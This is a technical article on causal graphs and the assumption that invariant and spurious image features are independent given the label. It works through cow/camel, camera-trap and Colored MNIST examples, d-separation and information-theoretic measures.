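# Are invariant and spurious features independent given the label? The causal graphs that justify or violate the assumption

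## Labels, features and causal graphs

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel". Many methods for keeping classifiers reliable in new surroundings depend on whether, among photographs labelled "cow", the shape of the animal gives any information about the background. The usual assumption is that it does not. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the photographs and their labels came about, and the standard tool for working that out is the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.

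### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

The cow and camel example comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network is trained on pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It reaches a low error with a simple rule, green for cow and beige for camel, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The rule fits the training pictures, but it relies on the background rather than the animal.

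The class recorded for a picture is its label (Y). The animal's shape is an invariant feature (X_inv) because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the pictures come from. The background is a spurious feature (X_sp) because it correlates with the label in the training data, but that relation can change. An environment (E) is a setting in which someone collects data, such as one country, one hospital or one camera site. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one environment show green pasture, against 90% from a second environment in a different country. A spurious correlation can therefore be real and strong, as the link between cows and grass is in both environments, but its strength varies, and in a third environment it might vanish.

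*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a paper on using spurious features, turns this into a definition. A feature is stable if the probability of each label given that feature is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. A picture with a cow's outline is about as likely to be labeled "cow" in one country as in another, whereas a picture with a green background is not. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) instead describes features by their meaning. Invariant features are the essential ones that define the class, such as the shape of a horse, and spurious features are those that should not inform the label, such as the grass under it. For cows and horses, the two descriptions pick out the same features.

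The classifier fails because of how it is trained. The standard procedure pools all the pictures and adjusts the network until its average error is low, so the network can use any feature that lowers that error, including the background. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling the pictures beforehand destroys the record of which picture came from where, and only that record could have shown that the grass was unreliable. In a new environment with cows on sand, the learned rule predicts the wrong class.

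Real software had failed to recognise cows on beaches before the example was used in the thought experiment. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99 but failed to detect cows on a beach. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A network trained at ten sites in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. The gap is not due to scenery alone, since lighting and camera type also differ between sites. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors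 fell to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double.

The same failure occurs in different tasks. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to decide whether a camera image contained a vehicle. Most of the training images with vehicles were taken in the daytime and most of those without were taken in the evening or at night, so the model tended to predict a car in daylight and no car in the dark. The problem also affects large vision-language models, which learn from web-scale collections of images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations in these models, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists background shortcuts among their weaknesses,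 even when the object is absent from the picture. Researchers also still use camera traps to test models. *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising wildlife across regions, is tested on pictures from the African savanna and from the American dataset that Beery and colleagues introduced.

### Independence, overall and within a class

Two variables A and C are independent when knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In symbols, P(a, c) = P(a) P(c) for all values a and c. They are conditionally independent given a third variable B when the same holds within every group of cases that share a value of B:

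P(a, c | b) = P(a | b) P(c | b)

for all a and c, and for every b that can occur. An equivalent form is often easier to think with: P(a | b, c) = P(a | b), or in words, once you know b, learning c as well does not change your estimate of a. The usual shorthand is A ⟂ C | B.

In the full collection of cow and camel pictures, shape and background are dependent. A hump makes sand more likely, because a hump usually means a camel and camels usually stand in deserts. The question about the cow pictures is whether any of this dependence remains once the camels are removed. It arises only because cows vary in shape. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, stress that stable features can vary within a class. The shape of a handwritten digit, for example, is a stable feature, but it varies with the writer's handwriting.

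Suppose 80% of cow pictures show green pasture. Independence given the label requires that 80% of the pictures of calves do too, as well as 80% of the pictures of Highland cattle, and so on for every look a cow can have. If most of the Highland cattle pictures show brown moorland, the condition fails, even though every label is correct and shape is still a good guide to the class.

### Three patterns of arrows

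A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. "Directly" means that the influence does not pass through any other variable in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, so adding a variable may split one arrow into two. Leaving out an arrow between two variables is a claim that neither directly affects the other. The graph does not show how strong each influence is.

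It nonetheless restricts the probabilities. If the causes left out of the diagram are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables breaks up into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

Every independence that a graph implies follows from this product. Three variables and two arrows can form only three patterns.

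In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. A and C are dependent, but they become independent once B is known. On a gas grill, for example, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame affects how well done the meat is. More gas tends to mean better-done meat, but if we already know the height of the flame, the gas level gives no further information about the meat.

A common cause, or fork, is the pattern A ← B → C. Falling air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and brings storms, so the reading predicts storms well although it has no effect on them. Once the air pressure is known, the reading does not improve the prediction, so here too A and C become independent given B.

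The third pattern reverses both rules. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C both cause B, and there is no arrow between them. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A lawn sprinkler turns on at random, so whether it is running gives no information about rain. Either the sprinkler or rain will make the grass wet. If you see that the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. A and C were independent, but knowing B made them dependent. This is commonly called "explaining away", because finding one cause of the wet grass makes the other less likely.

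People find the collider harder to accept than the other two patterns, perhaps because the sprinkler and the clouds never affect each other. The dependence is in what an observer can infer about one from the other within a restricted set of cases, here the days with wet grass. A dataset can be restricted in the same way. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of spurious correlation: a hidden common cause, and a common effect whose value is held fixed. It warns that a correction suited to one can introduce bias when the correlation comes from the other.

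Chains and common causes imply exactly the same independences. Data on A, B and C alone therefore cannot distinguish A → B → C from A ← B → C, or from the reversed chain A ← B ← C, however many examples there are. A collider implies a different set of independences, which no other graph on three variables with no hidden causes shares. For the cow pictures, we therefore don't need to know whether a cow's shape causes the label or the label causes the shape, as long as the arrow between label and background runs from the label to the background.

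### Longer paths and d-separation

Real problems involve more than three variables, and the rule that extends the three patterns to any graph is d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). A path is any run of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path;
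- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known.

Two variables are d-separated when the known variables block every path between them, and they are then independent given those known variables.

The second condition contains a trap. Knowing an effect of a collider opens the path just as knowing the collider does, though usually more weakly. Extend the garden example to

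timer → sprinkler → wet grass ← rain → traffic jam

and add one more arrow, from wet grass to muddy shoes. With nothing known, the collider at the wet grass blocks the path, so the setting of the sprinkler's timer gives no information about the traffic. Now someone comes in with muddy shoes. The shoes are evidence of wet grass, and if the timer was off, rain becomes more likely and so does a traffic jam. The path is open even though nobody has looked at the lawn. If you also learn whether it rained, the path closes again, this time at the rain, which is an ordinary link and not a collider. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, adapted from a text by Pearl, works through similar paths one rule at a time.

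Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) state in *d-Separation* that if two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph, and that if they are not, they are dependent in at least one such distribution. The second guarantee is weaker, so a dataset may still show an independence that its graph does not require.

Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It can fail when influences cancel exactly, as when one variable raises another along one path and lowers it by the same amount along a second path.

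Inferring dependence from a graph requires assuming faithfulness, but inferring independence does not. In linear models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness by cancelling exactly have measure zero, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a random choice of values would almost never hit them. In a finite dataset, however, near-cancellations can look much like exact ones.

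### The place of the label

The methods assume that X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, adopt this as the first premise of their theory and call it widely accepted in the literature on generalising to new environments. The label corresponds to B in the three patterns. The assumption holds if the label is the middle of a chain between the features or their common cause, and no other path connects them.

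If the label is a common effect of the invariant and spurious features, conditioning on it makes them dependent. Qin and colleagues note that people may use the background colour to decide on a label when a handwritten digit is too blurred to read. An annotator who does the same with blurred animals will write "cow" when the cow's outline is clear or when there is grass. Among the pictures labelled "cow", those without grass will then tend to have a clear outline, so shape and background are dependent within the class.

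The assumption can also fail when the label is not a collider. Chen and colleagues collected four causal graphs from earlier work on invariant features, and in two of them a hidden common cause links the shape to the background by a path that does not run through the label. They built their own theory on the other two, where the background is an effect of the label and the shape and background are therefore independent given the label. It is impossible to tell from a photograph of a cow on grass which of these graphs produced it. Whether the same two features satisfy the assumption can vary between datasets, because it depends on the label's position in the graph and on what else connects the features.

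## What the assumption says and what it is confused with

Several conditions in this literature resemble X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y, and one of them can usually hold only where this independence fails. Distinguishing them requires an exact definition.

### Three equivalent forms

For shape, background and label, the two forms of conditional independence given earlier become

P(x_inv, x_sp | y) = P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y)

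P(x_inv | x_sp, y) = P(x_inv | y)

for every label y and all values x_inv and x_sp that occur with it. Within a class, the background would not help even the best possible predictor of the shape, so the condition is stronger than zero correlation, which only rules out a linear relationship. The features can also swap places: within a class, the shape does not help to predict the background.

The third form replaces the yes-or-no condition with an amount:

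I(X_inv; X_sp | Y) = Σ P(x_inv, x_sp, y) log₂ [ P(x_inv, x_sp | y) / (P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y)) ] = 0

The sum runs over all combinations of shape, background and label. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one feature provides about the other once the label is known. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities factorise as in the first form. A small positive value means the assumption is nearly true.

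Suppose a collection holds 400 pictures of cows and 400 of camels, and you describe each animal's shape only by whether a hump is visible. Some cattle, such as zebus, have humps, and a camel photographed from the front may not show one.

| Pictures | On grass | On sand | Share on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows, hump visible | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Cows, no hump visible | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Camels, hump visible | 90 | 210 | 30% |
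| Camels, no hump visible | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All animals, hump visible | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| All animals, no hump visible | 240 | 160 | 60% |

Within each class, the background does not depend on the hump, so the assumption holds. Across the whole collection, humped animals stand on grass less often than humpless ones because most humped animals are camels.

With two classes, coded 0 and 1, the assumption determines how strongly the features depend on each other overall:

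P(x_inv, x_sp) − P(x_inv) P(x_sp) = P(Y=0) P(Y=1) × [P(x_inv | 1) − P(x_inv | 0)] × [P(x_sp | 1) − P(x_sp | 0)]

For humps and grass, with cows as class 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) × (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.05. So 20% of all pictures show a humped animal on grass, rather than the 25% that independence would give.

### Marginal independence, stability and the environment

Marginal independence, X_inv ⟂ X_sp, does not condition on the label. The formula shows that in a two-class problem it is incompatible with the assumption whenever both features are related to the label, because neither bracket is then zero for every value. Making shape and background independent across such a dataset therefore makes them dependent within at least one class. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an example in which the features are two independent fair coins, and the label is 1 when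 the coins differ and 0 when they match. The coins are dependent given the label, since knowing the label and one coin reveals the other.

Stability, the property that makes a feature invariant, means Y ⟂ E | X_inv. This condition does not involve X_sp, so it cannot guarantee anything about how the two features relate. For example, in an artificial dataset from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the label is a copy of X_inv with errors at a fixed rate, so X_inv is stable. But X_sp is generated from both the label and X_inv, so the features are dependent within each class.

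The assumption does not guarantee stability either. Suppose a second country has the same mix of shapes and backgrounds within each class as in the table, but three times as many cows. Shape and background are still independent given the label, but a humped animal is now a cow 50% of the time instead of 25%, so the hump is not stable.

Recent work also treats stability separately from whether X_sp adds information about the label. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classifies networks of nodes, such as molecules, by finding the part of the network that causes the label. It assumes that this part has a stable relation to the label, whether or not the rest of the network carries extra information about the label.

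Some papers also condition on the environment, assuming X_inv ⟂ X_sp | (Y, E). *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* calls features with this property complementary. Its main theorem conditions on Y alone, which is valid because the theorem concerns one test environment at a time, and E is constant within an environment. In pictures pooled from several environments, one version can hold without the other. Another related condition replaces X_inv with a model's prediction, which makes it a requirement on the model rather than on the data.

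### Fully informative invariant features

The condition most easily mistaken for the assumption has the same three variables in a different order:

Y ⟂ X_sp | X_inv

Once you know the shape, the background gives no further information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features fully informative if this holds in every environment, and partially informative if it fails in at least one.

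The hump in the table does not fully determine the label. A humped animal is a cow in 25% of cases, but in 44% if it stands on grass and in 12.5% if it stands on sand. Knowing the background therefore improves a guess based on the hump, even though the two features are independent within each class.

Ahuja and colleagues sort common test datasets by this distinction. One is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and each digit's colour depends on the resulting label. The colour therefore carries information about the label that the digit's shape lacks, and the shape is only partially informative. In a variant without the label errors, the shape is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people are like this variant, because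 annotators base the label on the object and ignore the rest, except when the object is blurred.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, write the two cases as recipes for generating data. In both, the label is a function of the invariant features, Y := f(X_inv). They differ in what the spurious features respond to:

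- full informativeness: X_sp := g(X_inv, E)
- partial informativeness: X_sp := g(Y, E)

In the equations for partial informativeness, the label lies between the two features, so they are independent given the label within each environment. In the equations for full informativeness, an arrow runs directly from X_inv to X_sp, and knowing the label does not block it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues omit random noise from these equations for brevity, but partial informativeness depends on the noise. Without it, X_inv would determine Y, and X_sp could add no information about Y.

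Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, argue that these two graphs are the only possibilities if there are no hidden variables, the invariant features are the label's only direct cause, and the spurious features do not affect the label even indirectly. But a graph in which both the shape and the label have arrows into X_sp also meets these conditions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention such mixtures. In general, a mixed graph satisfies neither the assumption nor full informativeness.

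Some authors define "spurious" in a way that assumes full informativeness. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, asked crowd workers to judge visual attributes that a neural network used to recognise 232 classes of photographs. Of the 1,160 pairs of class and attribute, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, such as fingers for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, but workers then counted a dog's limbs as spurious. They then defined core attributes as those that are part of the object's definition.

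For a more formal version, they use a graph in which the core attributes are a common cause of the label and the spurious attributes:

label ← core attributes → spurious attributes

This is a fork centred on X_inv rather than Y. It implies Y ⟂ X_sp | X_inv but leaves the features dependent within a class. For example, among images labelled "band aid", narrow plasters may appear on fingers more often than large square ones do. Singla and Feizi themselves call the definition incomplete because the graph may omit other common causes.

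### Why the two conditions rarely hold together

Suppose that the assumption and full informativeness are both true. Take any shape x_inv and label y that occur together. By the assumption, the shape does not help to predict the background once the label is known:

P(x_sp | x_inv, y) = P(x_sp | y)

By full informativeness, the label does not help to predict the background once the shape is known:

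P(x_sp | x_inv, y) = P(x_sp | x_inv)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

P(x_sp | x_inv) = P(x_sp | y)

for every pair (x_inv, y) that occurs. If every shape occurs with every label, we can hold the shape fixed and change the label from "cow" to "camel". The left side stays the same, so the right side must too, and cows and camels have identical backgrounds. The background is then unrelated to the label, and there was no spurious correlation to worry about.

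With two classes, this argument needs only one shared shape. If some humped outline occurs among both cows and camels, the background probabilities for that outline equal those for cows and also those for camels, so the two classes have the same background probabilities. With more classes, a chain of shared shapes is enough. If cows share an outline with horses, and horses share another with camels, all three classes must have the same background probabilities.

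The argument fails if no shape occurs in more than one class. The invariant features then determine the label, so full informativeness holds automatically, and the assumption is a separate condition that may or may not hold. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study this case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. To find out why standard training relies on spurious features even in easy tasks, they require both that a classifier using only invariant features make no errors and that X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y. In one of their tasks, five of the ten handwritten digits form one class and the other five form the second, so a digit's shape determines its class. They choose each digit's "background colour" using only its class, so a crooked 3 and a neat 3 have the same chance of getting a given colour.

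Whether this escape works depends on how much detail X_inv captures about the object. Animals in both classes can have a visible hump, but a complete outline would probably distinguish a zebu from a camel.

Label errors can again prevent the assumption and full informativeness from holding together. In a second model from Ahuja and colleagues, the shape determines a label that then flips with a fixed probability, regardless of either feature. Full informativeness still holds, since the background gives no information about the flips. But every shape now occurs with both labels, so the assumption must fail if the background correlates with the label. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the colour depends on the corrupted label, so the assumption holds and full informativeness fails.

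A few label errors make the features only slightly dependent, though. Suppose that shape identifies the animal perfectly, that 70% of cows and 30% of camels stand on grass whatever their exact shape, and that 1% of the labels in each class are wrong. A picture labelled "cow" is then less likely to have grass in it if it shows a camel, so shape and background are dependent within the class, but their conditional mutual information is only about 0.005 bits. Both conditions can therefore be nearly true in a carefully labelled dataset, even though they cannot both be exactly true.

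### When the assumption is empty

Imagine now that the only "shape" on record is the species, cow or camel. Within the class "cow", the invariant feature has a single value, and a constant is independent of everything. The assumption is then true of any dataset whatever, including one in which every zebu stands on sand and every other cow on grass. In terms of information,

I(X_inv; X_sp | Y) ≤ H(X_inv | Y)

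where H(X_inv | Y), the conditional entropy, measures in bits how much the invariant features still vary once the label is known. If it is zero, so is the dependence.

Theoretical examples often give X_inv a single value per class, because this keeps the mathematics simple. In the simplest task of Nagarajan and colleagues, X_inv equals the label and X_sp matches it with some probability, so the dataset consists of four points, one for each combination of class and background. A two-feature example in Ahuja and colleagues has the same form. Such examples satisfy both the assumption and full informativeness. They can show how a training method goes wrong, but they are not evidence that the assumption holds for pictures. Describing a real dataset only by its labels and backgrounds is not evidence for it either. The assumption rules something out only if X_inv varies within a class.

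### Unique and shared information

Another way to separate the assumption from full informativeness is to ask what kind of information the background carries about the label. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, use a technique called partial information decomposition. It divides the total information that X_inv and X_sp give about Y into four parts, none of them negative:

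- information unique to X_inv;
- information unique to X_sp;
- redundant information, which either feature provides alone;
- synergistic information, which only the combination provides.

The label made from two coins is purely synergistic, since neither coin alone gives any information about it.

The unique information in X_sp is the smallest value of I_Q(Y; X_sp | X_inv) over all joint distributions Q that have the same relation between label and shape, and between label and background, as the data. If the invariant features are fully informative, the real distribution already gives zero, so the minimum is zero. Halder and colleagues prove that a spurious feature then has no unique information about the label, so any information it does have is redundant.

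Under partial informativeness, the spurious feature may carry more information about the label than the invariant feature does, less, or the same amount. Suppose the label is the invariant feature plus random noise, and the spurious feature is the label plus further noise. If the first noise is much larger than the second, the spurious feature predicts the label better. The causal graph is a chain with the label in the middle, so the assumption holds whatever the noise levels.

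The cow and camel example shows what the decomposition can detect. In the earlier table, the background depended on the label, but in the next one it depends only on whether the animal has a hump. Whatever their species, 10% of humped animals and 90% of humpless ones stand on grass.

| Pictures | On grass | On sand | Share on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows, hump visible | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Cows, no hump visible | 270 | 30 | 90% |
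| Camels, hump visible | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Camels, no hump visible | 90 | 10 | 90% |

There are as many humped cows as before, and 70% of cows and 30% of camels still stand on grass. Yet the hump is now fully informative, and the features are strongly dependent within each class. The two datasets compare as follows, in bits:

| | Background follows the label | Background follows the hump |
|---|---|---|
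| Unique to the hump | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unique to the background | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Synergistic | 0.09 | 0 |
| Dependence within a class, I(X_inv; X_sp \| Y) | 0 | 0.41 |

The unique and redundant parts are identical because they depend only on each feature's relation to the label, which has not changed. Only the synergy differs. A hump and sand together are stronger evidence for "camel" than either alone when the background depends on the label, but the sand adds no evidence beyond the hump when the background depends only on the hump.

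A spurious feature can therefore have no unique information even though the invariant features are only partially informative. Full informativeness requires both the unique information in X_sp and the synergy to be zero, since I(Y; X_sp | X_inv) is their sum. The assumption does not correspond to any one of the four parts, but it does constrain them, because for any dataset

redundant − synergistic = I(X_inv; X_sp) − I(X_inv; X_sp | Y)

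Under the assumption the last term vanishes, so there is at least as much redundancy as synergy.

The same measure gives a surprising result for Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) found that the largest part was the unique information in the background, well above any information in the bird itself. Taken at face value, this means that the birds' appearance is not fully informative about the label, which is odd if a bird's species settles its label. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers compressed the images into a small number of clusters. This likely explains the result, because a cluster of similar-looking birds may contain both waterbirds and landbirds. Like "hump visible",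 a cluster is a coarse description that can be partially informative even when the animal itself leaves no doubt about the label.

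## When the label lies between the features or causes both

Three of the graphs with three variables and two arrows imply that shape and background are independent within each class: the chain X_inv → Y → X_sp, the reversed chain X_sp → Y → X_inv, and the common cause X_inv ← Y → X_sp.

### Three short derivations

For the chain from shape to background, the joint probability factorises as

P(x_inv, y, x_sp) = P(x_inv) P(y | x_inv) P(x_sp | y)

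Divide both sides by P(y). The left side becomes P(x_inv, x_sp | y). On the right, P(x_inv) P(y | x_inv) / P(y) equals P(x_inv | y) by Bayes' rule, so

P(x_inv, x_sp | y) = P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y)

which is the assumption. The reversed chain works the same way with the features swapped:

P(x_inv, y, x_sp) = P(x_sp) P(y | x_sp) P(x_inv | y)

Here P(x_sp) P(y | x_sp) / P(y) equals P(x_sp | y) by Bayes' rule. When the label causes both features, Bayes' rule isn't needed, because the joint probability is P(y) P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y), and dividing by P(y) leaves P(x_inv | y) P(x_sp | y).

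The derivations work because no factor contains both features. A direct arrow from shape to background would introduce the factor P(x_sp | x_inv, y), and a label caused by both features would introduce P(y | x_inv, x_sp). In general, neither factor splits into a part for the shape and a part for the background. The derivations hold regardless of how strong the influences are, how many classes there are or whether the data are faithful to the graph.

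### One dataset, three graphs

Suppose a collection holds 600 pictures of cows and 200 of camels. A hump is visible in 25% of the cow pictures and 75% of the camel pictures. With or without a visible hump, 70% of the cows and 30% of the camels stand on grass. Humped cows on grass then make up 105 of the 800 pictures, a proportion of 0.13125. Under each graph, this proportion is a product of different factors.

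| Graph | Factors | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Shape → label → background | P(hump) P(cow \| hump) P(grass \| cow) | 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.7 |
| Background → label → shape | P(grass) P(cow \| grass) P(hump \| cow) | 0.6 × 0.875 × 0.25 |
| Shape ← label → background | P(cow) P(hump \| cow) P(grass \| cow) | 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.7 |

All three products equal 0.13125, and the three graphs agree on the other seven combinations of shape, label and background too.

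Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states a theorem by Verma and Pearl that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph's connections without arrowheads, and a v-structure is a collider whose two causes are not connected. Our three graphs share the skeleton shape – label – background and have no v-structure, so they are Markov equivalent. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) calls an arrow reversible if turning it around gives a Markov equivalent graph. In the common-cause graph, reversing either arrow alone gives one of the chains, but reversing both makes the label a collider, and shape and background are no longer independent given the label.

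A test of X_inv ⟂ X_sp | Y therefore cannot distinguish the three graphs, but further assumptions sometimes can. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) discusses models in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. For two numerical variables, such a model usually fits in only one direction, although a linear model with Gaussian noise fits in both.

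### What stays fixed when the environment changes

The features are independent given the label under all three graphs, but which graph is right matters for what happens in a new environment. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism producing an effect carries no information about how its cause is distributed, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They illustrate this with gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be the same in species with different genomes.

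In the cow and camel graphs, each factor is a mechanism in this sense. The table below compares three countries where 70% of cows and 30% of camels stand on grass.

| | Equal numbers of cows and camels | Three times as many cows | More humped animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(cow) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| P(hump \| cow) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| P(hump \| camel) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| P(hump) | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.80 |
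| P(cow \| hump) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P(cow \| no hump) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If the label causes the shape, the country with three times as many cows differs from the first in only one mechanism, the share of cows. If the shape causes the label, both the mix of shapes and the way shapes determine labels must have changed, and it would be a strange coincidence for those changes to leave P(hump | cow) and P(hump | camel) exactly as they were. The reverse is true of the country with more humped animals, which differs in only one mechanism if the shape causes the label. Data from several environments can therefore contain evidence about an arrow's direction that data from one environment cannot.

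The table also shows that a shape can keep its relation to the label in two ways. Either P(y | x_inv) stays the same, which is the definition of stability used so far, or P(x_inv | y) does. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) separates the two by causal graph. In one example, a network screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in several clinics. The disease affects the retina, so P(x_inv | y) is the same everywhere, but the clinics may have different shares of sick patients, so P(y | x_inv) may differ. In another example, a model predicts a disease from medical tests, some of which measure its causes. For those causes, P(y | x_inv) stays the same. The features can be independent within a class in either case.

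A spurious feature can be unstable even if the mechanism that produces it never changes. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a numerical label:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

This is a chain from X₁ through Y to X₂. Once Y is known, X₂ varies only through its own noise, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Y. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. In both, the best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself. The best linear prediction from X₂ alone is 0.95 X₂ in the first and 0.98 X₂ in the second, even though the equation for X₂ is the same. The coefficient changes because predicting a cause from its effect depends on how widely the cause varies, and the variance of Y differs between the environments. A least-squares model given both features in the first environment puts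 a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and only 0.09 on X₁.

The combination of a cause and an effect can be stable where the effect alone is not. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies the same kind of chain under the condition that only the distribution of the causes changes between environments. In our notation,

P(y | x_inv, x_sp) ∝ P(y | x_inv) P(x_sp | y)

Both factors on the right are fixed, so a model using both features needs no adaptation. This does not hold for the cow pictures, because P(x_sp | y) changes from country to country.

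### Colored MNIST as a chain

In Colored MNIST, we know the graph because we know how the dataset was made. Arjovsky and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary class: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip this class with probability 0.25 to get the label.
3. Flip the label with a probability that depends on the environment to get a colour code. The probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.
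4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The causal graph is the chain

digit shape → preliminary class → label → colour

with one more arrow from the environment to the colour. The colouring does not hide the shape. As *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) points out, the finished image contains exactly the same information as the digit and its colour together.

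For 1,000 digits from each group, the expected numbers in the first training environment are:

| Digits | Label | Red | Green | Share red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 150 | 600 | 20% |
| 0–4 | 1 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 5–9 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 5–9 | 1 | 600 | 150 | 80% |

Among the images labelled 1, 80% are red, whether the digit is an 8 or a mislabelled 3. Shape and colour are therefore independent given the label. They are dependent overall, since 35% of the low digits and 65% of the high digits are red.

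Shape and colour are also independent given the preliminary class instead of the label, because the preliminary class also lies on the only path between them. Zeros and threes, for example, both belong to the class of digits 0–4, and 35% of each are red, however they were written. Label and colour, however, are dependent given the preliminary class. Among the digits 0–4, 57% of the red ones have the label 1, but only 8% of the green ones do. The shape is therefore only partially informative in this dataset.

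Other papers draw this dataset differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common cause: someone picks the class, then a digit from that class, and then adds the colour independently. To get the same data this way, you would pick the digit for label 1 from 5–9 three times out of four and from 0–4 otherwise. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, draw the label and the environment as causes of the finished image. Their graph treats the image as a single variable, so it doesn't show whether shape and colour are independent.

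Comparing environments does not distinguish the chain from the common cause here, because the environments differ only in how the colour depends on the label, and both graphs represent that dependence with the same factor, P(colour | label). We know that the shape comes before the label only because Arjovsky and colleagues published how they generated the data.

### The argument for photographs

Nobody has a recipe like this for ordinary photographs. The usual case for the assumption in object recognition rests on three premises:

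1. The class produces the object's appearance.
2. The class, or the person who made the dataset, fixes the context.
3. Nothing else links appearance and context.

Together they make the label a common cause of the two features.

Schölkopf and colleagues give the standard defence of the first premise. When someone writes a 7, the intention to write that digit causes the hand movements that produce the image, so the class causes the image. Predicting the class from the image then means inferring a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Similarly, an animal has the outline of a cow because it is a cow.

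Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, later refined this account. In their version, a particular brain state moves the hand, rather than the abstract class "7". The class groups together all the brain states that amount to intending a 7. Some of these lead to a seven with a dash through it and others to one without. I think this refinement matters more for the third premise than for the first.

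If writers who cross their sevens also tend to use lined paper, then the dash and the paper are dependent among the sevens, even though the class is a cause of both.

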